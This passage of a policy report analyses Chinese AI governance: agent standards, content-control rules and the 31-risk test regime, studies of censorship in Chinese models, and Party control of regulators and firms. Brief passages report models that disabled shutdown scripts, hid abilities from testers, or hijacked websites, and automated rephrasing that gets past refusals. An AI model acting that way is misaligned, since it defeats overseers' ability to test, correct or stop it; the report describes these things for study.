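In June the market regulator also published seven recommended standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the regulator plans to eventually make those on identity codes mandatory. A month later TC260 consulted on recommended safeguards for agents that deal with each other or with outside tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). Such standards make it easier to find out whose agent did something, and a user needs to know which agent acted for her before she can overrule it.

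### An office agent and a forbidden document

Suppose a sales manager tells an office agent to email a market report to forty customers. The agent's filter detects political material in one paragraph that Chinese content rules prohibit, but the manager wants the report sent anyway.

The decision to send the report probably belongs to the class that needs the user's authorisation, and she has given it. But item 6 begins by limiting all three classes to lawful choices, so her authorisation does not cover the forbidden paragraph. Without that condition, the agent would have to send the report. Item 5 also requires agents to comply with "mainstream societal values", and item 7 calls for built-in rules that keep them compliant in private as well as public settings. The refusal therefore stands even though the report is going to forty people and not to the internet.

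Even if the agent's refusal counts as one of its autonomous decisions, the user's final say does not let her override it, because that final say is subject to the same condition as her authorisation.

She still has the right to know, and this limits what the agent may do next. Telling her that it won't send the report, and why, fits item 6. Failing silently does not, because she would believe her customers had received the report. Nor does deleting the paragraph and sending the rest, because she never approved that version. Once she knows of the refusal, she can cut the paragraph herself, drop the email, or send the report from her own account and accept the legal risk.

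It is less clear who decided that the paragraph was forbidden. Regulators wrote the category, but the software company's filter applied it, and the company probably assessed the filter itself, since office work counts as low-risk. The filter could be wrong. If the paragraph only quoted the title of a banned book in a sales table, it might be lawful. The condition in item 6 would then be met, and the final decision would be hers. But the Opinions give her no appeal and set no deadline for the company to answer a complaint. The company also risks more by letting a forbidden paragraph through than by annoying a customer, so it has good reason to block too much. In doubtful cases, the company's judgement will usually decide.

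The result is different if the agent has drafted a lawful email to the forty customers and is about to send it without asking, but the manager objects. She can stop it, and under item 6 her decision prevails. Her final say is therefore a veto, which lets her keep an agent from acting but not make it break a rule.

The Opinions do not define "user", which could mean the manager or the employer that pays for the agent. Item 6 does not rank one above the other, so it would not settle the case if the employer's administrator had blocked all outside email. If the employer built the agent for its own staff, the coming mandatory standard may not apply, because it covers products offered to the public.

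Much of this would be similar in other countries. An office agent in Germany should also refuse to send a stolen customer list, even if its user insists, and few people would call that a loss of human control. The condition in item 6 has more effect in China because the law there forbids far more political speech, and because the condition also covers "social morality" and "mainstream societal values", which go beyond the law.

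### Who holds which decision

Applied to one agent, the texts divide control among several parties:

| Decision | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents may work in a sensitive sector, and whether a product there must be recalled | The CAC and sector regulators | Opinions, item 11 |
| What an agent may never do or send | Lawmakers and regulators | Laws and content rules; Opinions, items 5 and 6 |
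| How a filter applies those limits in an office product | The company, by self-assessment | Opinions, items 7 and 11 |
| Whether an agent takes a lawful action | The user | Opinions, item 6 |
| Whether to end a conversation with an AI companion | The user | Rules on human-like services |

Users make the most decisions, and for most people these matter most from day to day. An agent that may not spend money or send messages against its user's wishes is under human control in a sense the 2021 committee would have recognised. Regulators make fewer decisions, but theirs come first because they limit what users can choose.

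None of the 38 items gives a Party body a decision to make. The Party's influence comes through the law that limits the user's choices and through the CAC, where an official listed Xi Jinping Thought first among the considerations that guided the drafting.

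## Party control over what models say

The filter that stopped the sales manager's report applies limits that Chinese regulators first wrote for chatbots. The limits began as a list of political values in a 2023 rule, and companies check thousands of their models' answers against them before launch. The banned content includes challenges to the Party's rule, but also much that other governments would want to keep out of a chatbot.

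### From news feeds to chatbots

Xi described the purpose of this control on 25 January 2019, years before chatbots became popular. At a Politburo study session about the media, he called for "mainstream values" to steer algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭“算法”), so that the Party could better guide public opinion. Algorithms then mainly chose the articles and videos in people's news feeds. A feed can work as its owner intends and still show people far more celebrity gossip than Party messages, so Xi was asking for control over the owner's choices as much as over the software.

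The CAC and six other bodies extended the idea to text written by models. Their rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and are available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Party set out these twelve values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for individuals.

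Engineers can't test a chatbot for a value as vague as harmony, so the paragraph's practical requirements are in the list of banned content that follows. The list starts with inciting subversion, overturning the socialist system, endangering national security and harming the nation's image, then covers separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The English version translates 颠覆国家政权 as "subversion of national sovereignty", but the phrase means subverting state power, an offence for which Chinese courts have imprisoned dissidents. The other four paragraphs of Article 4 cover discrimination, business ethics and intellectual property, the rights of other people, and the accuracy and transparency of the service.

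Officials gave three reasons for the Measures in a question-and-answer text. The first was to carry out Xi's instructions and the Party leadership's decisions. The second was to promote the healthy development of generative AI. They said the technology had caused problems such as false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security, and bias, but did not mention criticism of the Party. The third was to implement existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

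Article 9 makes the company responsible for a chatbot's answers as their producer, so it cannot argue, as a search engine can, that it only pointed to someone else's page. If the company finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records of what they did and report them.

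Article 2 limits these rules to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model and offers it only abroad falls outside the Measures. Foreign companies that serve the mainland public are covered. If their services break the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against them, which in practice can mean blocking them.

### Thirty-one risks and how to test for them

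TC260's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, defines which answers count as violations and how many a company may get wrong. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups, which follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 in order.

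The main text of the standard contains only two of its thresholds, a 5 per cent limit on bad content in a data source and a 90 per cent pass rate for answers. The rest are in an appendix marked "for reference", as part of a suggested method of assessment. Analysts outside China often report them all as requirements. A company that wants its application to succeed has good reason to treat them that way, but it could in principle justify using another method.

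The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, the company samples it. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company must exclude the source. It samples again after collection. Because the limit applies to whole sources, a foreign news site that often reports on Chinese dissidents could be excluded, including its articles on unrelated subjects such as sport.

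The company then filters what remains. The appendix suggests that people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and that at least 96 per cent of them should be clean. Software should check at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample should be clean.

Developers can save some of this work by starting from a corpus that someone else has filtered. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built one called WanJuan, and its release notes describe filtering to align content with "mainstream Chinese values". Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, write that DeepSeek used WanJuan for the Chinese training data of its image model VL2. They think these values probably match the 31 risks. The match can only be loose, because the laboratory published its paper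 on the corpus in September 2023, before TC260 had written its list.

At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers, defined as its direct output before any other processing, must contain none of the 31 risks. A company therefore cannot pass by filtering the model's answers before they reach the user, and has to train the limits into the model. Those limits remain in the weights if the company later publishes them.

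For this test, the appendix suggests a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month, from which testers draw 1,000 for people to judge and 1,000 for software to judge. The company should also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it should refuse at least 95 per cent, and a bank of at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

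The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about China would fail. It has to discuss the political system without inciting anyone to overturn it or harming the nation's image. The safest way to do that is to repeat the official account, so the tests encourage approved speech as well as refusals.

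The appendix also sets minimum numbers for each risk, and these show which risks the drafters weighted most heavily. Multiplying the minimum for each risk by the number of risks in a group gives the group's total.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions | Minimum questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
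| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| All risks | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |

The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 terms, and the company should update it every week. The minimums cover only a quarter of the library and a little over half of the 2,000 test questions, so the company chooses the rest.

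The refusal test is stricter on politics than the 90 per cent rule. The three most plainly political risks are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. If a company includes only the minimum number of questions on these risks, they make up 150 of its 2,000 test questions, or 7.5 per cent, so a model could get them all wrong and still pass by getting the others right. The same risks account for at least 60 of the 500 questions a model should refuse, or 12 per cent. A model that answered all of those would refuse at most 88 per cent of the 500 and fail.

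Once the service is running, the company still screens what users type, must suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employs staff to monitor quality and keep up with national policy. A model that runs on the user's own phone needs a built-in module that checks its output against keywords and can upload its logs when the phone is online.

None of the 31 risks concerns a system that acts outside anyone's direction. Elsewhere, the standard calls on companies to look for backdoors and prepare emergency measures, but it includes no test of whether a model obeys a shutdown order or deceives its testers.

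### Filing as the gate

The standard gets its force from the security assessment and filing that Article 17 of the Measures requires of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category broad enough to include almost any public chatbot. The drafters wrote in their introduction that the standard supports the filing process. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) cites CAC figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava.

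Regulators also monitor companies after filing. Pan and Xu quote Carnegie Endowment research on CAC teams that audited models and focused particularly on politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported afterwards that Baichuan, a model developer, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that companies such as the security firm 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

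These checks give chatbot companies the same reason to block too much that makers of office agents have. The 5 per cent limit on wrong refusals is meant to counter this, but CEIAS points out that the questions used to measure it are not public and that companies most likely write them themselves. A company can then pass the test with harmless questions far from any sensitive topic and still refuse harmless questions that come closer to one.

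Chinese engineers who spoke anonymously to the magazine Initium Media compared the work to Whac-a-Mole, with trainers trying to anticipate users' next euphemisms. In one of the magazine's examples, retold by Ryan and colleagues, a user asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi, and the chatbot ended the conversation.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

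Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

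- Baichuan, 60 per cent;
- DeepSeek, about 36 per cent;
- Ernie Bot, 32 per cent;
- ChatGLM, 10 per cent;
- the American models, between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

DeepSeek's answers also missed the key facts completely about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This may be a hallucination rather than censorship, but either way it misinforms a user who has never heard of Liu.

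The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM may also have differed because it came out of a university, and they say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

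Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tried to isolate the political element in models' refusals. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the cities were Beijing and Shanghai than when they were Washington and Atlanta. General caution cannot explain that difference, because the requests were otherwise the same.

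Liu and colleagues also found that the models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. It also fits the reference to "social mobilization" in Article 17. But the models were less selective than the censors, since they also refused some criticism that would mobilise nobody. To test whether the models were confusing criticism with organising, the researchers asked them only to classify the requests. The models could tell the two apart, but their refusals did not follow the distinction.

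The evidence for a broader difference between countries was much weaker. Liu and colleagues gave Chinese and American models requests for help with harmful political projects, such as rigging an election, and with other harmful tasks of similar severity. The gap between the two groups of models was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. However, about a quarter of the possible ways to relabel the eight models would have produced a difference at least as large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked about people and events that are sensitive in China, because American developers also have reasons to make their models refuse to help rig an election.

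Training data also explains part of the pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports for Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although neither is a Chinese model. Censors have already removed material from the Chinese internet text that models learn from. Pan and Xu tested for this effect by asking questions in both languages. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

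Missing data also cannot explain why a model answers questions on a topic in English but refuses them in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Other models answered the Chinese questions but took the official line, which reviewers found in 94 per cent of Qwen's answers and 78 per cent of DeepSeek's. A user who counted only refusals would therefore have rated Qwen as open. The sample was small, at 32 questions per model.

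### When the weights leave China

The same model may answer differently depending on who runs it. Ryan and colleagues showed this by asking models to describe about 200 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, along with three control groups, and to explain the context of each picture in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. For Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Zhipu's GLM 4.5V, they compared answers from the developer's own international service with answers from a US company running the published weights.

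| Model | Run by | How often it answered about sensitive images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba's international service | Fewer than 30% |
| Qwen3 VL | An American provider | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| GLM 4.5V | Zhipu's international service | Never on Party leaders or Uyghur protests; fewer than 30% on five other topics |
| GLM 4.5V | An American provider | Nearly always |

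Most of the refusals therefore came from filters around the models, which did not apply when someone else ran the weights. Alibaba's filter was also crude, blocking 15 per cent of a control group of images that mostly showed protests elsewhere, such as Black Lives Matter marches. On the American servers, Qwen answered questions about every control image. The refusals that remained in Chinese were written replies rather than error messages, so Ryan and colleagues conclude that Alibaba probably trained them into the model. The standard tests unprocessed output, which gives developers a reason to train refusals into their models.

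Running a model abroad did not make its answers neutral. The Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" and "reform" when shown pictures of Tiananmen. Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of Falun Gong when asked in English about a photograph of the group's protest in London, but in Simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". Ryan and colleagues also found clear signs of moderation in ChatGPT's answers, and Google's Gemini was the most open. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the project, but the institute has published its images, responses and search patterns, so others can check the results.

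Researchers have also studied models that they can run themselves, without a company's filter. *R1dacted* (2025) examines published versions of DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it. CEIAS summarises its result as censorship in the model, not just in DeepSeek's app. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models also show the gap between requests about China and requests about other places.

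The limits can also affect questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS used OpenRouter to ask four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. When asked about Australia's view of the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, but most of its answer praised China's peaceful development under the Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi shifted to official Chinese messages in about one in three answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four. The shift depended on the topic, regardless of whether the country was friendly to China.

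The language of the question made a large difference for three of the four models. On the ten most sensitive topics, 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin had substantial official content. GLM-5's share rose from 8 per cent in English to 62 per cent in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14 per cent. All four models did badly on Taiwan, including Qwen, which answered a question about Taiwanese food by stating that the island belongs to China.

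These figures are uncertain because an AI model, Claude, scored the answers, CEIAS asked each question only once, and OpenRouter passes requests to different providers, which may add their own instructions. The results describe what an ordinary OpenRouter user would see, but cannot show how much of the behaviour comes from the models' weights. The Measures do not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an American website, and affect them only because developers do not usually build a separate model for export.

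A determined user can often get around a model's refusals. Liu and colleagues used software that kept rephrasing a refused request until the model answered or the attempts ran out. In their preliminary results, the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get past. A user inside China could try the same thing, but the company running the model can suspend her account and report her.

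### Does "AI safety" here mean information control?

Colville's view, in an article for China Media Project, that Chinese companies understand 安全 primarily as political security rests largely on this standard. He acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards, but he considers key parts of the state's idea of safety unsafe by the standards of freer societies. He cites a set of sample test questions, partly produced by a body that helped draft the standard, in which the testers treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Ryan and colleagues found that the testers also count a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

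A counterargument is that most of the list protects people. CSET noted that some risks in a 2024 forerunner of the standard, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's censored internet. CSET translated 安全 in the final standard as "safety" because it judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, although the official English title uses "security".

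A count of the 31 risks supports the reply. Sixteen concern harm to people through discrimination or violations of their rights, five concern business, two concern reliability, and eight fall under core socialist values. Ryan and colleagues call this last group the largest in their chart of the risks, but the discrimination group contains more risks, with nine. Even among the eight, only subversion, national security and image, and separatism are plainly political. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and false information would appear on many countries' lists, and the last item covers anything else the law prohibits.

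Core socialist values make up about a quarter of the risks but get a larger share of the testing, with 64 per cent of the minimum keywords and 47 per cent of the minimum questions to refuse. The seven risks to other people's rights, including privacy, health and reputation, require no keywords or refusal questions. This is partly because a keyword list can catch a banned slogan much more easily than a breach of privacy. But discrimination is also hard for software to recognise from single words, and each kind still requires 100 keywords.

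The sample questions also show that more than three of the risks are political. If testers can classify public art under extremism, a category that looks universal also serves political purposes. Colville is right about which risks come first and what the political ones cover, but his evidence does not show that the other 23 are included only for appearance. The standard that stops a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen also helps protect Chinese users' medical histories from leaks.

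Safety measures and political censorship are hard to tell apart in a model's behaviour, because both produce refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how readily 19 models help to spread different political claims, including claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the models treated the China-critical claims much like harmless ones, with compliance dropping by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83 per cent) than with the harmless ones (70 per cent). Political censorship accounted for part of the high refusal rates that had made models from two Chinese laboratories look responsible.

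Political control can also make a model less safe in the ordinary sense. CrowdStrike research cited by CEIAS found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as a note that the program was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 per cent, although the programming task had nothing to do with politics. The research does not show that anyone intended this. None of the standard's five groups of risks would cover these flaws, because the code contains no forbidden content.

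## Party control over regulators, companies and the armed forces

Filters and training limits restrict what a chatbot can write, but someone must also be able to order a company to change them or take a service offline. Chinese regulators gave such orders before chatbots were common. On 10 April 2018 the broadcasting regulator told ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi because it found the content vulgar, although the software had no fault. The app used recommendation algorithms to serve jokes and short videos. Zhang Yiming, the company's founder, apologised the next day and promised to build core socialist values into ByteDance's technology, strengthen its Party organisation, and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

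In that case a state agency gave the order, and the company responded in part by expanding its Party work. For AI companies today, the order would most likely come from the CAC, which is both a Party and a state body.

### One office with two names

The CAC is the state name of an office whose Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the same staff work under both names. Xi chairs the commission, which is a Party body. In its 2018 list of government institutions, the State Council described the arrangement as one institution with two nameplates (一个机构两块牌子) and placed the office among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.

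Officials choose between the CAC's Party and state names to suit the task. The 2026 order for a mandatory standard on AI agents uses the Party name, while the CAC used its state name when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022. Sometimes both names appear together. A legislative committee's report on the Cybersecurity Law amendment, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, lists officials from both offices as attending the committee's meeting on 28 September 2025.

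The state name has legal uses that the Party name lacks. The Legislation Law gives agencies the power to issue binding rules. In 2023 lawmakers extended it beyond ministries and other State Council bodies to "institutions specified by law", a phrase broad enough to include the CAC. A company can in principle sue the CAC over a fine, but it could not challenge an instruction from the commission that led to the fine, because Chinese courts do not hear administrative suits against Party bodies. The arrangement also helps in an emergency because a decision by the commission reaches the regulator without passing through another ministry.

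The CAC can also act without issuing a formal order. In July 2025 it summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, had security flaws. The CAC cited calls in the US Congress for chips with tracking functions and claims that Nvidia could already shut chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a remote shutdown switch. The CAC was concerned that a foreign company or government could stop a Chinese AI system.

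### What the Cybersecurity Law added

The Cybersecurity Law's new articles on Party leadership (Article 3) and AI (Article 20) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Geopolitechs, some members of the legislature's Standing Committee wanted the law to include Xi's ideas on building China into a "cyber power", and the committee responded with Article 3. Members, local governments and the public asked for an article on AI.

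Article 3 gives no Party body the power to issue orders and sets no penalty, so its practical effect depends on arrangements that already existed, above all the CAC's status as both a state regulator and a Party office. The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific, because it puts the central leading body for national security, a Party commission, in charge of decisions on data security.

Lawmakers changed Article 20 slightly before passing it. On 24 October 2025 the committee proposed that the state "innovate" in supervising AI. Lawmakers dropped that word from the version they passed four days later, under which the state is to promote the application of AI as well as its sound development. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor, wrote in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* that the article writes into law a balance between development and security that earlier CAC rules had already struck. Cowhig's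 *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026) provides an English translation. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) linked the article to a turn towards regulating AI sector by sector.

Neither article lets anyone stop an AI system. The powers to suspend a business or close a website or app are in the penalty articles, and they apply mainly to content. The amended law treats two kinds of failure by an ordinary network operator as follows:

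| Stage | Neglecting protection duties, including the duty to report incidents (Article 61) | Failing to stop, remove or report prohibited content (Article 69) |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | Warning; fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan possible | Warning; fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan possible |
| Refusal to correct, or more serious harm | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan, with possible suspension or closure |
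| Gravest cases | Up to 2 million yuan | Up to 10 million yuan, with possible suspension or closure |

The starting fine for a company that conceals a break-in is much smaller than for one that leaves a forbidden post online. Operators of critical infrastructure can also be fined 10 million yuan for neglecting their protection duties, about $1.43 million at the rate in the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). This tenfold increase drew the most attention. Article 61 does not mention closure, even for these operators.

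Under Article 60, the State Council can also approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public security. Courts can order a company to stop infringing someone's rights, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance on AI disputes, including those over cloned faces and voices. But the Cybersecurity Law gives regulators their clearest power to shut down a service whose operator has failed to control information.

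### Party members and state shareholders in companies

Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to let a Party organisation operate and to provide the conditions it needs. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three full Party members, so almost every sizeable AI company has one. Its powers depend on who owns the company.

In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. China Mobile, one of the three bodies drafting the mandatory standard on agents, works this way. The Party constitution gives Party organisations in private companies a weaker role, which is to guide the firm in obeying the law, lead the trade union and support the firm's healthy development. These duties would not allow the Party secretary of a private laboratory to order its engineers to shut down a model.

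A company Party secretary's other job may matter more than the Party post. At ByteDance in 2018, the Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also editor-in-chief, which gave him a manager's authority over content. Companies rarely describe what their Party committees do, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a committee shapes decisions or only organises study sessions.

State shareholdings give officials a more definite role in companies. During the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, state entities took board seats in some of them, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The usual method is a "special management share", which foreign journalists call a golden share. A fund linked to the CAC buys about 1 per cent of an operating subsidiary and appoints a director. In 2021 an entity owned by such a fund and two other state bodies did this at a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance,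 appointing Wu Shugang, who had worked at the CAC. A similar fund later bought a stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba.

The social media company Weibo told American investors that the state shareholder with 1 per cent of its subsidiary could appoint a director of the subsidiary and veto certain decisions about content and future financing. These specific contractual powers are a form of party control, although the shareholder is a state fund. ByteDance said that its own arrangement was a condition for Chinese media licences and did not affect its business abroad.

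These shares do not give their holders direct control over every Chinese model. The known ones are in subsidiaries that hold licences for news, video or social media, which do not necessarily include the team that trains a model such as Alibaba's Qwen. A director with a veto can block a decision but cannot personally operate a system, and would have to rely on the engineers if they lost control of an agent.

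### An hour to tell the regulator

Officials can order a halt only if they know something has gone wrong. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines for any incident above the lowest of four grades. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report to its sector regulator and the police. An ordinary company has four hours to inform the provincial branch of the CAC. If the incident is in one of the two highest grades, the provincial branch must inform the CAC in Beijing within another hour.

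The first report covers what happened, the damage so far, what the company has done and what help it needs. The company files a fuller report within 30 days of the end of the incident. Companies that report late, leave things out, lie or conceal an incident face heavier punishment if this causes serious harm. Those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive lighter punishment or none.

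The definition of an incident includes software defects as well as attacks, so it would cover an agent that deleted a hospital's records by mistake. But an incident must also harm a network, its data or the services that run on it, and negatively affect the state, society or the economy. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework describes three kinds of behaviour as a warning, one of which is a model hiding its abilities from testers. If a model did this in a closed laboratory, it would probably not qualify as an incident, because it would not yet have damaged anything. The developer could then decide whether to tell anyone, at least under these measures.

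### The security minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the CAC's magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, who signed it as Party committee secretary and minister of state security, in that order. His ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. It also reports to the Party's top body for political and legal affairs, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen's article lists six risks:

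- "hostile forces" using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten political, institutional and ideological security;
- cyberattacks that AI makes cheaper and faster, with the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
- foreign spying, and leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products;
- countries that use their lead in AI to restrict technology and build closed systems in the name of national security;
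- opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions, which existing law often fails to keep up with;
- warfare in which AI moves from a supporting part to a key one, as he thought it had in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of these is an AI system that acts outside anyone's direction. Chen came closest to describing one when he discussed open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which Chinese users nicknamed the "lobster". He listed them under leaks, and his concern was that someone else could remotely take over a user's device.

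Taiwan's United Daily News reports in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026) that China's minister of state security's first remedy for AI threats was to uphold the Party's overall leadership and apply two principles, that the Party manages the internet and that the Party manages data. He then called for better cooperation between departments, a platform for supervising AI safety, and regular guidance on risks for companies and officials. The text translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) begins with Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI.

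Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, contrasts Chen's article with the American debate about AI that escapes human control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times that Chinese officials fear, for example, a fake video in which Xi seems to announce something he never said. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said that Beijing was approaching its talks with Washington that month as a matter of rivalry and did not see AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, similarly describes Chen as seeing the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats.

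Those descriptions fit Chen better than they fit the government as a whole. He heads an intelligence service and works mainly on threats from hostile people, so it is unsurprising that his list differs from an engineer's. One day after his article appeared, TC260, which works under the same regulator that publishes the magazine, released version 3.0 of the Framework, which describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts. Chen's own ministry then took up the subject on 17 September, when it described an AI that had "hijacked" websites and secretly set up an "underground forum", in the words of a China News Service headline.

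Still, the difference in emphasis would matter if the same officials had to divide their time between the two concerns. A supervision platform would monitor political rumours by looking for coordinated accounts and forbidden words, and loss of control by looking for agents that acquire permissions or computing power nobody gave them. Chen called for one platform without specifying which signals it should collect.

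### AI that watches officials

The Party also uses AI to control the officials it governs through. Its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the state's anti-corruption body share staff, and are another case of one organisation with both a Party name and a state name. The commission's local branches use software to compare payments, contracts and welfare records. Lü Jingsheng described some of the results in an October 2026 article for Kunlunce, a neo-Maoist research platform. Cowhig's *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (2026) translates the article.

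In Yuechi County in Sichuan, the software flagged a nursing home that was spending 20 per cent more on each very poor resident than the county average. Investigators found that its deputy director had fabricated care subsidies. In Xuyong, another Sichuan county, a search of nearly ten years of records turned up 35 abnormal winning bids for rural projects. Investigators opened cases against seven people and detained one. In Jingmen, in Hubei, a Party inspection office built 43 analytical models, which flagged over 3,900 suspicious entries and yielded 85 leads.

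Only about one in 46 flagged entries in Jingmen became a lead, which suggests that people still do most of the judging. Lü wrote to promote these tools and gave no figures for officials who were wrongly suspected. Cowhig more usefully points out that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A local Party secretary who controls both could direct the software at rivals and away from friends.

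The humans who control these systems are inspectors, and the officials being watched have no right to halt them. Some may have done so anyway. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that an earlier system called Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 and that several local governments had switched it off, partly because it made their staff uncomfortable. If so, local officials kept human control over a system meant to strengthen the Party's control over them.

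### The armed forces

Human control and party control appear together most openly in the armed forces, because military law and doctrine require party control while Chinese diplomats call internationally for human control.

In a position paper on military AI in December 2021, China asked governments to keep weapon systems always under human control and to ensure that people can stop them at any time. In July 2022 it submitted a working paper to the UN group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, and proposed two classes. An unacceptable autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

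1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

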